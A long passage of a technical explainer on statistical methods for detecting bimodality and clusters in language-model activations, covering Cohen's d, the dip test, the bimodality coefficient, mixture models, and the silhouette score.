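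The cutoff of 2 is only approximate when the widths differ. Schilling and colleagues' results for a group half as wide as the other imply a boundary at a D of about 1.8 if the narrow group makes up 30% of the data, and about 2.3 if it makes up 70%. With larger differences in width, the combined distribution can have two peaks even when D is well below 2. Suppose 90% of prompts are varied and have a standard deviation of 1, while the other 10% come from a single template, have a standard deviation of 0.1 and average 1 unit higher. D is 1.4, but the varied prompts form a broad peak and the template prompts form a taller, narrow one. The dip between them is about a fifth lower than the broad peak. *CuBAS* (2026), a machine-learning paper that uses D to check for two peaks, also cautions that the measure assumes groups of similar width.

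### Why human height has one peak

Statistics textbooks often use the heights of men and women as an example of a two-peaked distribution. In a well-known photograph from 1975, Brian Joiner's students at Penn State stand in rows by height and form two clear peaks. Schilling and colleagues checked the example against a US health survey. Men in their twenties averaged 69.3 inches with a standard deviation of 2.92, and women 64.1 inches with a standard deviation of 2.75. That gives a D of 1.83 and an AUC of 0.90. The combined distribution would need a gap of at least 6.1 inches to have two peaks, but the actual gap is 5.2 inches, so it has a single peak with a fairly flat top.

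Joiner's students were 5.6 inches apart on average, which is still too small a gap to produce two peaks. A dip as deep as the one in the photograph would normally need a d of about 3. Schilling and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the extra peak. Students round their heights to favoured values, such as six feet. Chance also matters more than usual, because the six one-inch bars in the middle of the distribution have nearly the same expected count, so small random differences determine which ones stand out. A similar photograph from 1914 also shows two peaks, even though all 175 students in it were men. A histogram of 200 activations with a d near 2 has the same flat top and is as easy to misread.

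### Other shapes and more dimensions

The d = 2 rule also depends on the groups being normal. Došlá (2009) derived separate conditions for several other shapes in *Conditions for bimodality and multimodality of a mixture of two unimodal densities*. Groups with more extreme values than a normal curve can form two peaks at a smaller gap. For Student's t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails, the same bending argument gives a boundary of d = 1.63. The boundary calculated from Schilling and colleagues' figures is about 1.74, because their formula places the points where the curve changes its bend slightly too far out. Flat groups need a larger gap. Two perfectly flat groups of equal width overlap until d reaches 3.46, and the combined histogram is highest where they overlap.

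Ray and Lindsay (2005) proved a similar rule for many dimensions in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures*. If two normal groups have the same covariance matrix, their combined density has two peaks in the full space exactly when it has two peaks along the direction that separates the groups best. There is then no need to search other directions, but the choice of direction still matters. In the earlier example of a noisy and a quiet dimension, d was 0.62 along the difference of averages and 2.06 along the best direction. With equal shares, the combined density therefore has two peaks in the full space, though barely, while the histogram along the difference of averages has one.

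If the groups spread in different directions, the number of peaks may not match the number of groups. In one of Ray and Lindsay's examples, two equally large groups lie in a plane, one stretched horizontally and the other vertically. Their combined density has three peaks, and the tallest is where the groups cross, far from both averages.

### Cutting a single distribution in two

As the earlier flat histogram cut at 0.5 showed, a large d can occur without any second peak. The same is true of a bell-shaped distribution. Take activations that follow a single normal curve with standard deviation σ, cut them at the average, and label the halves "low" and "high". The average of each half is 0.798σ from the cut, so the averages are 1.596σ apart. The standard deviation within each half is σ√(1 − 2/π) = 0.603σ. Hence

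d = 1.596/0.603 = 2.65.

AUC is exactly 1, yet the combined distribution is still the original normal curve, with its only peak at the cut and no gap. Two normal groups of equal size with the same d would have a lower AUC of 0.97, but their combined distribution would have two peaks with a 19% dip between them. The distance-based silhouette score, which a later section covers, can also make the two halves look like clusters.

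Ashman's D doesn't help here if we calculate it from the labels, since it is also 2.65, which is above the cutoff of 2. It is informative only if we estimate the components from the data alone and they describe the data well.

A distribution can have a single peak even when d is very large. Suppose a neuron's activation stays very close to 0 on 99% of tokens, which we label "silent", and is spread evenly between 0 and 100 on the other 1%, which we label "active". The histogram has one peak at 0 and a long, flat tail. The two groups' averages differ by about 50. The active tokens have a standard deviation of about 29, but they are so rare that the pooled standard deviation is only about 2.9, which gives a d of about 17. AUC is again about 1. If the active tokens were rarer, d would be even larger. So no value of d or AUC implies two peaks unless we also know the shape of the distribution within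 each group.

### Labels made with a threshold

Cut distributions are common in interpretability because many labels are thresholds on a continuous quantity. For example, a researcher might have a language model rate each answer for harmfulness from 1 to 10 and call everything above 5 harmful. Psychologists call this dichotomization. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues examine its best-known form, the median split, in detail in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*.

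Some research on confidence uses a threshold to divide scores into two groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained linear probes to predict semantic entropy, a measure of a language model's uncertainty, from the model's activations. Semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers to a question and grouping them by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Ten answers that all agree give 0, a nine-to-one split gives 0.33 and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The paper converted these scores into "high" and "low" labels, using the threshold that minimizes the sum of squared distances between the scores and their own group's average. Such a threshold always exists, whether or not the scores have two peaks, and for a single normal curve it is the average. *KA2L* (2026) also splits semantic entropy to label questions as known or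 unknown to a model, and *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) splits it to train probes for uncertainty.

These labels are suitable for training a probe, but they can make a gradual signal look like two states. Suppose a projection and an uncertainty score each follow a normal curve and have a correlation of r, and we label the prompts by cutting the score at its average. Then

d = 1.596r/√(1 − 0.637r²).

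A correlation of only 0.5 gives a d of 0.87, a large effect on Cohen's scale, and an AUC of 0.73. A correlation of 0.9 gives a d of 2.06 and an AUC of 0.94. In both cases the projections follow a single normal curve, and uncertainty changes gradually along it.

Actual entropy scores need not be normally distributed, and many may well be 0 if a model answers many questions consistently. Plotting the scores before splitting them at the threshold would show their distribution. In a plot of each projection against its original score, a steady slope across the threshold suggests a gradual signal, while a jump there would be a reason to look for two states.

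## How can two peaks be detected without labels?

Neither Cohen's d nor AUC determines the number of peaks, so researchers who want to count them mostly use one of three methods that need no labels: the bimodality coefficient, the dip test, or a comparison of how well one and two normal curves fit the data. These methods often give different results for the same activations because only the dip test measures peaks directly.

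### The bimodality coefficient

The coefficient uses two standard measures of shape. Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, in standard deviations, and is 0 for a symmetric distribution. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the same distance, so extreme values raise it strongly. A normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. In a large sample,

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis.

BC lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 only when the data take exactly two values. A flat distribution has a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis of 1.8, so its BC is 1/1.8 = 5/9, or about 0.556. Researchers read higher values as a sign of two peaks, because moving data from the middle into two humps lowers the kurtosis, which raises BC.

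For smaller samples, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give the formula

BC = (g² + 1) / (k + 3(n − 1)²/((n − 2)(n − 3))),

where g is the skewness and k is the kurtosis minus 3, both corrected for sample size. Their note also corrects code from Freeman and Dale (2012), in *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process*. MATLAB's standard kurtosis function doesn't subtract the 3, so with that function the code adds 3 to the denominator twice. No symmetric distribution can then score above 0.25, however far apart its peaks are. Freeman and Dale, who used different functions themselves, are co-authors of the correction.

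Even the correct coefficient misses clear peaks. For two equally large normal groups of equal width, the kurtosis is

3 − 2δ⁴/(1 + δ²)², with δ = d/2.

The second peak appears once d exceeds 2, when BC is only 0.40. At d = 3, the dip between the peaks is 36% deep, but BC is only 0.49. BC doesn't reach 5/9 until d is about 3.7, when the dip is 64% deep.

### Units that are usually silent

In language models, false alarms are the bigger problem. Suppose a unit is zero on most tokens and exponentially distributed on a small share p of them, so that large activations are rarer than small ones. If the active values average 1, their squares average 2, their cubes 6 and their fourth powers 24. For small p, the overall mean is close to zero, and

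skewness² ≈ (6p)²/(2p)³ = 4.5/p and kurtosis ≈ 24p/(2p)² = 6/p.

BC therefore tends to 4.5/6 = 0.75, and it is already 0.748 when 1% of tokens are active. The distribution has only one peak, at zero, and the density falls steadily from there, so skewness alone has raised the coefficient.

Many neurons have this kind of distribution because they use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If a ReLU's inputs follow a single normal curve centred on zero, its outputs have a BC of 0.68. The features of sparse autoencoders also have this kind of distribution. These autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to rewrite activations as combinations of many features, each zero on most inputs. A scan for neurons or features with a BC above 0.556 will therefore find many that are merely sparse.

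For rare features, BC depends almost entirely on the shape of the active values. If they are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, BC tends to 0.94 even though there is no second peak. If they follow a normal curve centred on 5 with a standard deviation of 1, there is a second peak and BC tends to 0.97. If their logarithms follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, the long tail brings BC down to 0.37. No cutoff reliably separates features with a second peak from those without one. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports anecdotally that feature activations often have several peaks, especially in early layers. BC would be a poor way to check this, because sparse features with one peak can score just as high.

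Pfister and colleagues illustrate the problem with made-up samples of 100 values. One skewed sample has a single peak, but its BC is above the threshold. A very similar sample with a clear second peak has a lower BC, because the extra peak reduces the skewness. They also point out that nobody can derive the coefficient's probability distribution, which rules out a proper significance test.

### How the dip test works

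The dip test uses the cumulative distribution, the share of values at or below each point. This curve gets steeper up to a peak and flatter after it, so data with two peaks make it steepen and flatten twice. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) defines the dip as the largest vertical gap between the observed curve and the closest cumulative curve of a single-peaked distribution.

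The dip is largest when half the values lie very close to 0 and half very close to 1. The observed curve jumps from 0 to 0.5 at the first cluster and from 0.5 to 1 at the second. A single-peaked distribution can have only one jump, so its curve must rise gradually through the other cluster, where it differs from the observed curve by at least 0.25. MIT's course notes *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic* (2012) prove that no dip can exceed 0.25.

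The dip is half the excess mass, which Xu, Bedrick and colleagues (2014), in *A Comparison of Statistical Tools for Identifying Modality in Body Mass Distributions*, describe as the smallest share of the data that would have to move to leave only one peak. For two equal normal groups with a d of 3, the dip is about 0.016, so a little over 3% of the data would have to move.

The test compares the observed dip with the dips of random samples of the same size from a flat distribution to judge whether it could be due to chance. A flat distribution is the hardest single-peaked case to tell apart from two peaks, because it has no definite peak and small chance gaps easily look like dips. Chance dips shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so multiplying dips by √n makes them comparable across sample sizes. Lange (2004), in *p-values for the dip test*, quotes the original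 paper's example, in which 63 values have a dip of 0.059. Multiplying by √63 gives 0.468. The scaled dip of a flat sample exceeds 0.474 about 10% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.1.

With bell-shaped data, this comparison makes the test very cautious. In simulations with a single normal curve, *Z-Dip* found false positives in 0.3% of samples of 20 to 50 values and practically none in larger samples, although the nominal rate was 5%. Xu and colleagues note that a less cautious calibration exists, but the standard R package doesn't use it.

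The p-value is the fraction of flat samples that would have a dip at least as large as the one observed. It doesn't give the probability that a second peak exists. *On Bactrian glitch-size distributions* (2025), an astronomy paper about sudden changes in the spin of pulsars, reports a p-value of 0.313 and wrongly concludes that the distribution is roughly 70% likely to be bimodal. About 31% of flat samples would have a dip at least that large, so the test gives no good evidence of a second peak.

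The dip test handles silent units better than BC does. The definition in the MIT notes allows a single-peaked distribution to have any number of identical values exactly at its peak. A unit that is usually zero, with exponentially distributed values when active, therefore counts as having one peak. If its active values instead form a hump around 5, it counts as having two.

### Small second peaks and very large samples

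The dip test often misses peaks in small samples. *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), an R package, includes an example with two groups of 50 values, three standard deviations apart. According to a comment in the code, the result is usually not significant. The underlying distribution has a dip of only 0.016, while 10% of 100-value samples drawn from a flat distribution have a dip above 0.047. This 10% threshold falls to 0.016 only with about 800 values.

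A small group is harder still to detect. If it makes up a share p of the data, it can contribute at most p/2 to the dip, however far away it lies. With 200 prompts, the dip has to exceed about 0.034 to be significant even at the 10% level, so the test will rarely detect a group of fewer than 14. For a feature that is active on 1% of tokens, the limit is 0.005. Even if all its active values were far from zero and close together, the test would need about 9,000 tokens to detect them. Normally distributed groups need more data than this, because their tails partly fill the gap. In Freeman and Dale's simulations with 2,000 values, the dip test detected a second group of equal size when it was about 3 standard deviations away. A group that made up 10% of the data had to be about 5 standard deviations away, and one that made up 5% about 7.

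Very large samples cause the opposite problem, making negligible peaks statistically significant. With a million tokens, a dip of 0.0005 is significant at the 10% level, even though moving 0.1% of the tokens would be enough to remove the second peak. *Z-Dip* shows two similar histograms with the same negligible bump far from the main peak. The dip test finds one peak in the sample of 1,000 values and more than one in the sample of 100,000. The second result is strictly correct because the bump exists, but a bump that small is of little help in understanding how a network works. Dependence between tokens from the same document can further exaggerate the bump's statistical significance.

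### The standardised dip

*Z-Dip* proposes a score that researchers can read without looking up a threshold for each sample size:

Z = (dip − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the dip in flat samples of the same size. The paper estimated both from 20,000 simulated samples at each of 183 sizes, from 4 to 72,000 values. A Z above 1.85 corresponds to a p-value below about 0.05. On 88,528 distributions of the political leanings of YouTube users, this cutoff and the ordinary dip test agreed 99.9% of the time.

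Z, the paper's measure of how strongly data depart from a single peak, is comparable across sample sizes only when the data have one peak. The paper presents it as comparable in general, but also derives that Z grows with the square root of the sample size when there is more than one peak. One strongly two-peaked distribution had an average Z of 12 in samples of 51 to 100 values and 87 in samples of more than 1,000. A feature measured on more tokens can therefore get a higher Z without being any more two-peaked.

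To fix this, *Z-Dip* suggests drawing random subsets of 100 values from a large sample and averaging their scores. It finds that 30 subsets give stable results. This removes the effect of trivial bumps, but the test then has only the power it would have with 100 values. Two equal groups three standard deviations apart would probably no longer count as two-peaked, and a group making up 2% of tokens would contribute about two values to each subset. For activations, it seems better to report the dip itself, which settles at a fixed value as the sample grows, or twice the dip, as the share of data that would have to move to leave a single peak.

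### Rounded activations

Low-precision numbers can make the dip significant even when there is no second peak. The MIT notes prove that the dip is at least half the share of the data at the second most common value. The bound uses the second most common value because the most common one can sit at the peak. Continuous data rarely repeats a value, but language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128, so different activations in that range can round to the same value.

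Suppose an activation follows a normal curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 2. After rounding to multiples of 0.5, about 10% of inputs share the value 100 and nearly as many share the value 100.5. This makes the dip at least 0.048, which is significant at the 10% level with 200 prompts. With a million tokens, the result is significant at the same level if just 0.1% of them share the second most common value. This can happen in practice because residual streams contain a few dimensions with very large values. Researchers can avoid this false positive by computing the activations at higher precision, or by adding random noise as wide as one rounding step before running the test.

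### One normal curve or two

The third method fits a single normal curve to the data, then a mixture of two, and compares the fits by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the fitted density at each data point. The mixture always fits at least as well as the single curve because it has five adjustable numbers instead of two, so AIC and BIC subtract a penalty for the extra three. Under AIC, the mixture is the better model if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 3. Under BIC, it must raise it by more than 1.5 times the natural logarithm of the number of values, or about 8 for 200 values and 21 for a million.

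These penalties protect against fitting noise, but not against mistaking a single non-normal peak for two. Two normal curves generally fit a skewed peak better than one does, and the improvement grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows slowly or not at all. For example, exponentially distributed values with an average of 1 can be cut at 1.7 and a normal curve fitted to each part. Even this rough fit raises the log-likelihood by about 0.16 per value compared with a single normal curve. On average, two components therefore score better than one under AIC with about 20 values and under BIC with about 35, though the density has only one peak. The same can happen when data have heavy tails on both sides, because a narrow and a wide curve with the same centre fit them better than one curve does.

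Comparing the likelihood of one component with that of two fails for units that are often exactly zero. One of the two components can centre on zero and become ever narrower, which raises the likelihood without limit, so the comparison always favours two components. If the software sets a minimum width, the result depends on that width.

*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* found that a model comparison taken unchanged from brain research favoured two states in 989 of 12,000 simulated language-model datasets that varied smoothly.

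### Freeman and Dale's comparison

Freeman and Dale compared the three methods for psychologists, who often take two peaks in reaction times or hand movements as evidence of two mental processes. They drew values from a normal curve and shifted 0 to 50% of them by 1 to 8 standard deviations. They then raised all the values to a power from 1 to 5 to add skew. They used four sample sizes from 250 to 2,000 and ran each of the 1,760 resulting settings ten times.

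| Method and criterion | Reported two groups when there was one | Reported two groups when there were two |
|---|---|---|
| BC above 0.555 | 21% | 65% |
| Dip test, p below 0.05 | 0% | 58% |
| AIC lower for two components | 81% | 94% |

A summary table in Freeman and Dale's paper gives slightly different figures, including 14% false positives for BC and 65% hits for the dip test. The dip test separated the two cases best on both sets of figures, and Freeman and Dale recommend it.

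The 81% for AIC is probably a result of the design, because four of the five powers distort the normal curve. A method that chose two components for every distorted sample and almost never for an undistorted one would reach about 80%. Standard normal values also include negative numbers, which stay negative when raised to odd powers. If the procedure was carried out as described, samples with only one group would have symmetric distributions with heavy tails at powers 3 and 5, so some of AIC's errors may reflect heavy tails rather than skew.

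The hit rates also understate how well the dip test detects peaks. Freeman and Dale counted any second group as bimodal, even one only 1 standard deviation away. But in the runs without added skew, 23 of the 80 combinations of distance and share have only one peak, by the condition derived in the previous section. When the dip test correctly found no second peak for these 23 combinations, the result counted as a miss. AIC's hit rate, in contrast, overstates how well it detects a second group, because AIC favoured two components in most samples anyway.

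Freeman and Dale also tested the methods on real data. In two earlier experiments, people had classified typical faces by moving a computer mouse to the label "male" or "female". In a third, the labels swapped places on half the trials just as the movement began, so people had to change course. The curvature of the 940 ordinary movements should have one peak, and that of the 813 movements in the third experiment should have two. BC and the dip test classified both sets correctly (the dip test's p-values were 0.12 and below 0.0001), while AIC favoured two components for both.

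### Choosing a method

For a projection measured on a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, the dip test is the best default. A significant result is good evidence of a second peak if the values are not heavily rounded, but a non-significant result is weak evidence of a single peak, particularly if one group is small. With millions of tokens, the p-value is nearly useless, and the size of the dip is more informative. For a sparse feature, it helps to examine the nonzero values separately, because the second peak would appear as a hump among them away from zero.

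Mixture models are useful when there is independent reason to expect two roughly normal groups, for example to estimate how large the groups are or to find groups too close together to form two peaks. The mixture's fit should also be compared with that of a single skewed or heavy-tailed curve. The bimodality coefficient (BC) is at most a quick first check for roughly symmetric data. Pfister and colleagues suggest using it with the dip test and trusting the result mainly when the two agree. But BC is often high for sparse units whether or not they have two peaks, so agreement adds little to the dip test.

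The folding test, a newer method, folds the data at a point so that the two sides overlap, then checks how much the variance shrinks. Becquart, Archimbaud and colleagues (2026) show in *A Note on the Folding Test of Unimodality* that the test misses three equally large, evenly spaced peaks, and propose folding a second time to detect them.

Researchers who test many neurons also need a stricter threshold. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) divides the significance level by the number of coordinates times the number of data points. For 4,096 coordinates and 200 prompts, a level of 0.05 becomes about 0.00000006. Maechler and Ringach's software can estimate p-values by simulation, but its default of 2,000 flat samples is too few to measure p-values below about 0.0005. If researchers instead search for a direction that shows two peaks, they should run the dip test on data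 they didn't use in the search. *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) describes finding the direction on one half of the data and testing it on the other.

A histogram should accompany the result of any method, because no single statistic shows where the peaks are, how large they are or whether the second one is just a few rounded values. Narrow bins can create false peaks. With 200 activations in 50 bins, each bin holds four on average and its count varies by about two through chance alone, so false peaks are almost certain.

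The same is true of smoothed curves, which replace each data point with a small normal curve and add these up. The width of these small curves is the bandwidth. Xu and colleagues drew the body sizes of boreal forest mammals with three bandwidths to show that more smoothing leaves fewer peaks. For two equal normal groups with a d of 3, a bandwidth of at least 1.12 within-group standard deviations removes the dip between the peaks. A reader who doesn't know the bandwidth can't tell whether a single hump comes from the activations or from the smoothing.

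## What does the silhouette score say about clusters?

The silhouette score measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. It needs only the distance between every two points and a partition, which assigns each point to a cluster, so unlike the dip test it works on whole activation vectors as well as on projections. It doesn't test whether clusters exist. In the thousands of dimensions of a residual stream, it can be close to zero even for groups that a single cutoff on one projection separates almost perfectly.

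The statistician Peter Rousseeuw introduced the score in 1987. For each point, let a be the average distance to the other points in its own cluster. Then take the average distance to the points of each other cluster, and let b be the smallest of these averages. The point's silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which lies between −1 and 1. As Teng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?*, explain, a value near 1 means that the point fits its cluster well, a value near 0 that it sits on a boundary, and a value near −1 that it may belong elsewhere. A point alone in its cluster has no a, and gets 0 by convention. The silhouette score of the partition is the average over all points.

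### Six points and two partitions

Suppose three harmless prompts have projections 0, 1 and 2, and three harmful ones have projections 4, 9 and 10. For the harmful prompt at 9, the mean distance to the other harmful prompts is a = (5 + 1)/2 = 3, and the mean distance to the harmless ones is b = (9 + 8 + 7)/3 = 8. Its silhouette is s = (b − a)/max(a, b) = 5/8, or 0.63. For the harmful prompt at 4, a is 5.5 and b is 3, so s is −2.5/5.5 = −0.45. If k-means splits the same six numbers into two clusters, it groups the prompt at 4 with the harmless ones, and every silhouette changes.

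| Partition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By label | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.74 | −0.45 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| By k-means | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |

The score of 0.53 measures how well the researcher's labels match the distances between activations, while 0.76 measures how compact and well separated two clusters are after an algorithm chose them for being compact. A paper that reports 0.76 as evidence that the network separates harmful from harmless prompts is using the wrong score, because 0.76 was computed on the algorithm's clusters instead of the labeled groups.

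The two uses also have different baselines. Shuffled labels score about 0, so a label score well above 0 is evidence that the labelled groups are separated. K-means clusters never score near 0 on a single projection, even if the data contain no clusters.

### A single normal distribution scores 0.55

Take activations that follow one normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best cut into two clusters is at the mean. Each half has an average distance from the cut of m = √(2/π) = 0.798. For a point at distance x from the cut,

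b = x + m and a = x(4Φ(x) − 3) + 4φ(x) − m,

with φ and Φ as defined earlier. At the cut, a and b are equal and the silhouette is 0. At x = 1, a is 0.54 and b is 1.80, so the silhouette is 0.70. Averaging numerically over the whole curve gives 0.55.

Many papers interpret the score with a verbal scale from Kaufman and Rousseeuw's 1990 book *Finding Groups in Data*. It calls scores above 0.70 strong structure, 0.51 to 0.70 reasonable structure, 0.26 to 0.50 weak structure that could be artificial, and anything lower no substantial structure. On this scale, the two halves of a single bell curve have reasonable structure. (Their AUC is 1 and their d is 2.65, as an earlier section showed.)

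The same calculation for other distributions along one direction shows that the score tracks peaks poorly. The last column gives the share of variance left within clusters after the split.

| Distribution | Peaks | Score of the k-means halves | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One normal curve | 1 | 0.55 | 36% |
| Flat | None | 0.63 | 25% |
| Two normal groups, d = 2 | 1 | 0.58 | 32% |
| Two normal groups, d = 3 | 2 | 0.64 | 25% |
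| Two normal groups, d = 4 | 2 | 0.71 | 19% |

When k-means splits the data in two, a flat distribution scores almost as high as two groups with a 36% dip between their peaks. Scoring the true labels instead of the k-means halves gives 0.39 for d = 2 and 0.57 for d = 3. So two real groups need a d of nearly 3 for their true labels to score as high as the k-means halves of a single bell curve.

Researchers often use the score to choose the number of clusters. They partition the data into two clusters, then three, then four, and keep the number with the highest score. This procedure can never return one cluster, because b is undefined without a second cluster. Teng and colleagues, for example, search from 2 to 20 clusters.

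The largest recent benchmark, *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited* (Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski, 2025), tested the silhouette and 25 other indices on 16,177 artificial datasets, each partitioned with eight clustering algorithms. Simpson et al. left out the 11.5% of cases in which an algorithm found no partition close to the true one, because they saw no meaningful way to score an index there. The benchmark therefore measures how well the silhouette picks among partitions when a good one is available, but doesn't test how it behaves when there are no clusters to find.

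### Methods that can return one cluster

The gap statistic, from Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), compares the data with a flat distribution over the same range. For each number of clusters k, let W(k) be the total squared distance of points from their cluster's average. W(k) always falls as k grows, so the question is whether it falls faster than it would without clusters:

Gap(k) = average of ln W(k) over flat samples − ln W(k) in the data.

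The method returns the smallest k for which Gap(k) is at least Gap(k + 1) minus an allowance for simulation error. It can return k = 1 because W(1) is defined as the total squared distance from the overall average.

As the last column of the table shows, splitting a flat distribution in two leaves 25% of the variance, so ln W falls by 1.39. Splitting a normal curve leaves 36%, and ln W falls by only 1.01, so Gap(2) is 0.37 lower than Gap(1) and the gap statistic correctly returns one cluster. With two groups at d = 4, the split leaves 19%, and the gap statistic returns two clusters. At d = 3, the split leaves 25.3%, slightly more than for the flat distribution, so the gap statistic returns one cluster even though the histogram has two peaks.

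The gap statistic can also wrongly indicate more than one cluster when the histogram has a single peak. This happens for the mostly silent neuron in an earlier section, because splitting its values leaves only 11% of the variance within the clusters.

SigClust, from Liu, Hayes, Nobel and Marron (2008), uses a single normal distribution as the reference instead of a flat one. It splits the data with k-means and records the share of variance that remains within the clusters. It then draws many samples from a multivariate normal distribution with the same variances as the data, splits each sample the same way, and reports how often the share is at least as low as in the data. Shifting or rotating the data doesn't change this share, so the simulation needs only the variance along each principal direction. These variances are hard to estimate from, say, 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, so SigClust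 assumes that a few are large and the rest are equal.

With enough data from one direction, SigClust gives a significant result for every row of the table except the first, including the flat distribution and the two groups whose combined distribution has a single peak. A significant result means that the data split into two clusters better than data from a single normal distribution would, which is evidence against a single normal distribution but doesn't show that the data have two peaks.

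### Why the score falls with dimension

So far the points have been single numbers. Now take two spherical normal clouds in D dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres a distance d apart. The difference between two points from the same cloud has a variance of 2 in each dimension, so their squared distance averages 2D. For two points from different clouds it averages 2D + d². When D is large, nearly all squared distances are close to these averages. Hence a ≈ √(2D), b ≈ √(2D + d²), and

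s ≈ 1 − √(2D / (2D + d²)).

For large D this is about d²/(4D), so doubling the dimension halves the score. The table compares two clouds at d = 4 with a single cloud cut in half through its centre.

| Dimensions | Two clouds, d = 4 | One cloud, cut in half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 4,096 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The AUC along the line between the two centres is 0.998 in every row, so the groups are equally easy to tell apart throughout. But their rating on the verbal scale would fall from reasonable structure to none. In 4,096 dimensions, a silhouette score of 0.5 would require a Cohen's d of about 157.

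The baseline score, which comes from cutting a single cloud of points in two, also falls as the number of dimensions grows. Even a score of 0.04 can therefore be informative, since in 100 dimensions it is about six times the baseline. Comparing a score with one from reference data that has the same dimensions and variances is more useful than reading it on the fixed scale, which doesn't account for either.

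The silhouette score falls when extra dimensions add spread without adding separation, as they do if harmful and harmless prompts differ along one direction and vary along thousands. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, seems to find no such fall. He tested 24 indices, including the silhouette, on data with five clusters in 5 to 350 dimensions, and for well-separated normal clusters all but one index held steady or improved. But he measured how far an index at the correct number of clusters stands out from its values at one cluster more and one fewer, rather than how high it is. His cluster centres also differ in many dimensions at once, so the squared distance between them grows roughly in proportion to D. When d² grows in proportion to D, the formula above gives a constant score.

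### Effective dimension

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions. The score then depends on T, the total variance within a group summed over all dimensions, and on Δ, the distance between the centres in raw units:

s ≈ 1 − √(2T / (2T + Δ²)).

Δ/√T is the separation S that *The Concept Allocation Zone* tracks across layers, so in high dimensions S and the silhouette score carry the same information. The S of 1.17 for credibility in GPT-2-XL would correspond to a silhouette score of about 0.23.

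The approximation works only if distances within a group are nearly equal, which depends on the effective dimension. This is the number of directions over which the variance is in effect spread. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal directions of the data,

effective dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The effective dimension is the squared trace of the covariance matrix divided by the trace of its square. With equal variance in 4,096 directions, it is 4,096. If one direction has a standard deviation of 100 and the other 4,095 have a standard deviation of 1, it is about 2. For normally distributed activations, squared distances within a group have a standard deviation of √(2/effective dimension) times their average. That is 2% of the average with equal variances and about 100% with one dominant direction.

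The silhouette score can be near zero even when the effective dimension is low. Suppose two groups are 4 standard deviations apart along one of the 4,095 low-variance directions. The dominant direction adds 10,000 to the total variance, so the silhouette score is below 0.001, even lower than for the spherical clouds. The score rises only if the groups differ along a direction that accounts for much of the variance.

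Small samples also distort the estimate. The covariance matrix of 200 activations has at most 199 directions with nonzero variance, so the estimated effective dimension can't exceed 199. For a truly spherical cloud in 4,096 dimensions, 200 activations would give an estimate of about 190. If a paper reports an effective dimension close to its number of prompts, the estimate probably reflects the sample size.

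### Distance, scale, size and shape

The score also depends on the distance measure. The two halves of a single normal curve score 0.55 with ordinary distances but 0.71 with squared distances, which is high enough to count as strong structure. In high dimensions, squaring the distances roughly doubles a score near 0.

Cosine distance, a common choice for activations, is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For small angles it is proportional to the squared angle. If all activations share a large common component, the angles between them are small and cosine distance behaves like squared distance. Subtracting the overall average from every activation would then change the silhouette score computed with cosine distance but not the one computed with Euclidean distance.

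Some software uses the distance to a cluster's centre instead of the average distance to its points. *Understanding the Theoretical Guarantees of DPM* (Schütt and Mohammadi, 2025) describes this version. For the two clouds in 100 dimensions, it gives 0.07 instead of 0.04. Scores from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same distance metric and the same version of the score.

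High-variance directions can dominate whichever distance a researcher chooses. In the first section's example, k-means splits the data along an unrelated direction with a standard deviation of 40 instead of along the harm direction. The harm labels then have a silhouette score of about 0, while the k-means clusters have a score of about 0.55. Dividing the values along each direction by their standard deviation raises the harm labels' score to roughly 1/3. In a full residual stream, this would also magnify thousands of low-variance directions that may contain only noise.

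Unequal cluster sizes cause a different problem because the score averages over points, not clusters. If 990 honest conversations average 0.6 and 10 deceptive ones average −0.2, the overall score is 0.59. Reporting each cluster's average would reveal the negative score. Teng and colleagues tested unequal sizes in simulated networks, with distances based on the links between nodes. When one of three groups held 80% of the nodes, the score was often highest with too few clusters, since merging the small groups raised the average. In sparse networks it was sometimes highest with too many. The averaging works the same way for activations, although they are not networks.

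Groups can also be perfectly separated and still score badly because of their shape. For example, two rings might share a centre and have radii of 1 and 5. A point on the outer ring is on average 6.4 from the other points on its ring but only about 5.1 from those on the inner ring, so its silhouette is −0.21, even though the rings are 4 units apart.

In Simpson and colleagues' benchmark, where all clusters were roughly round, the silhouette was among the best indices for choosing the number of clusters. It picked the best available partition in 57% of cases on the larger collection of datasets. Its ranking of the candidate partitions correlated with a ranking by agreement with the true clusters at 0.69 on average, the highest of the 26 indices.

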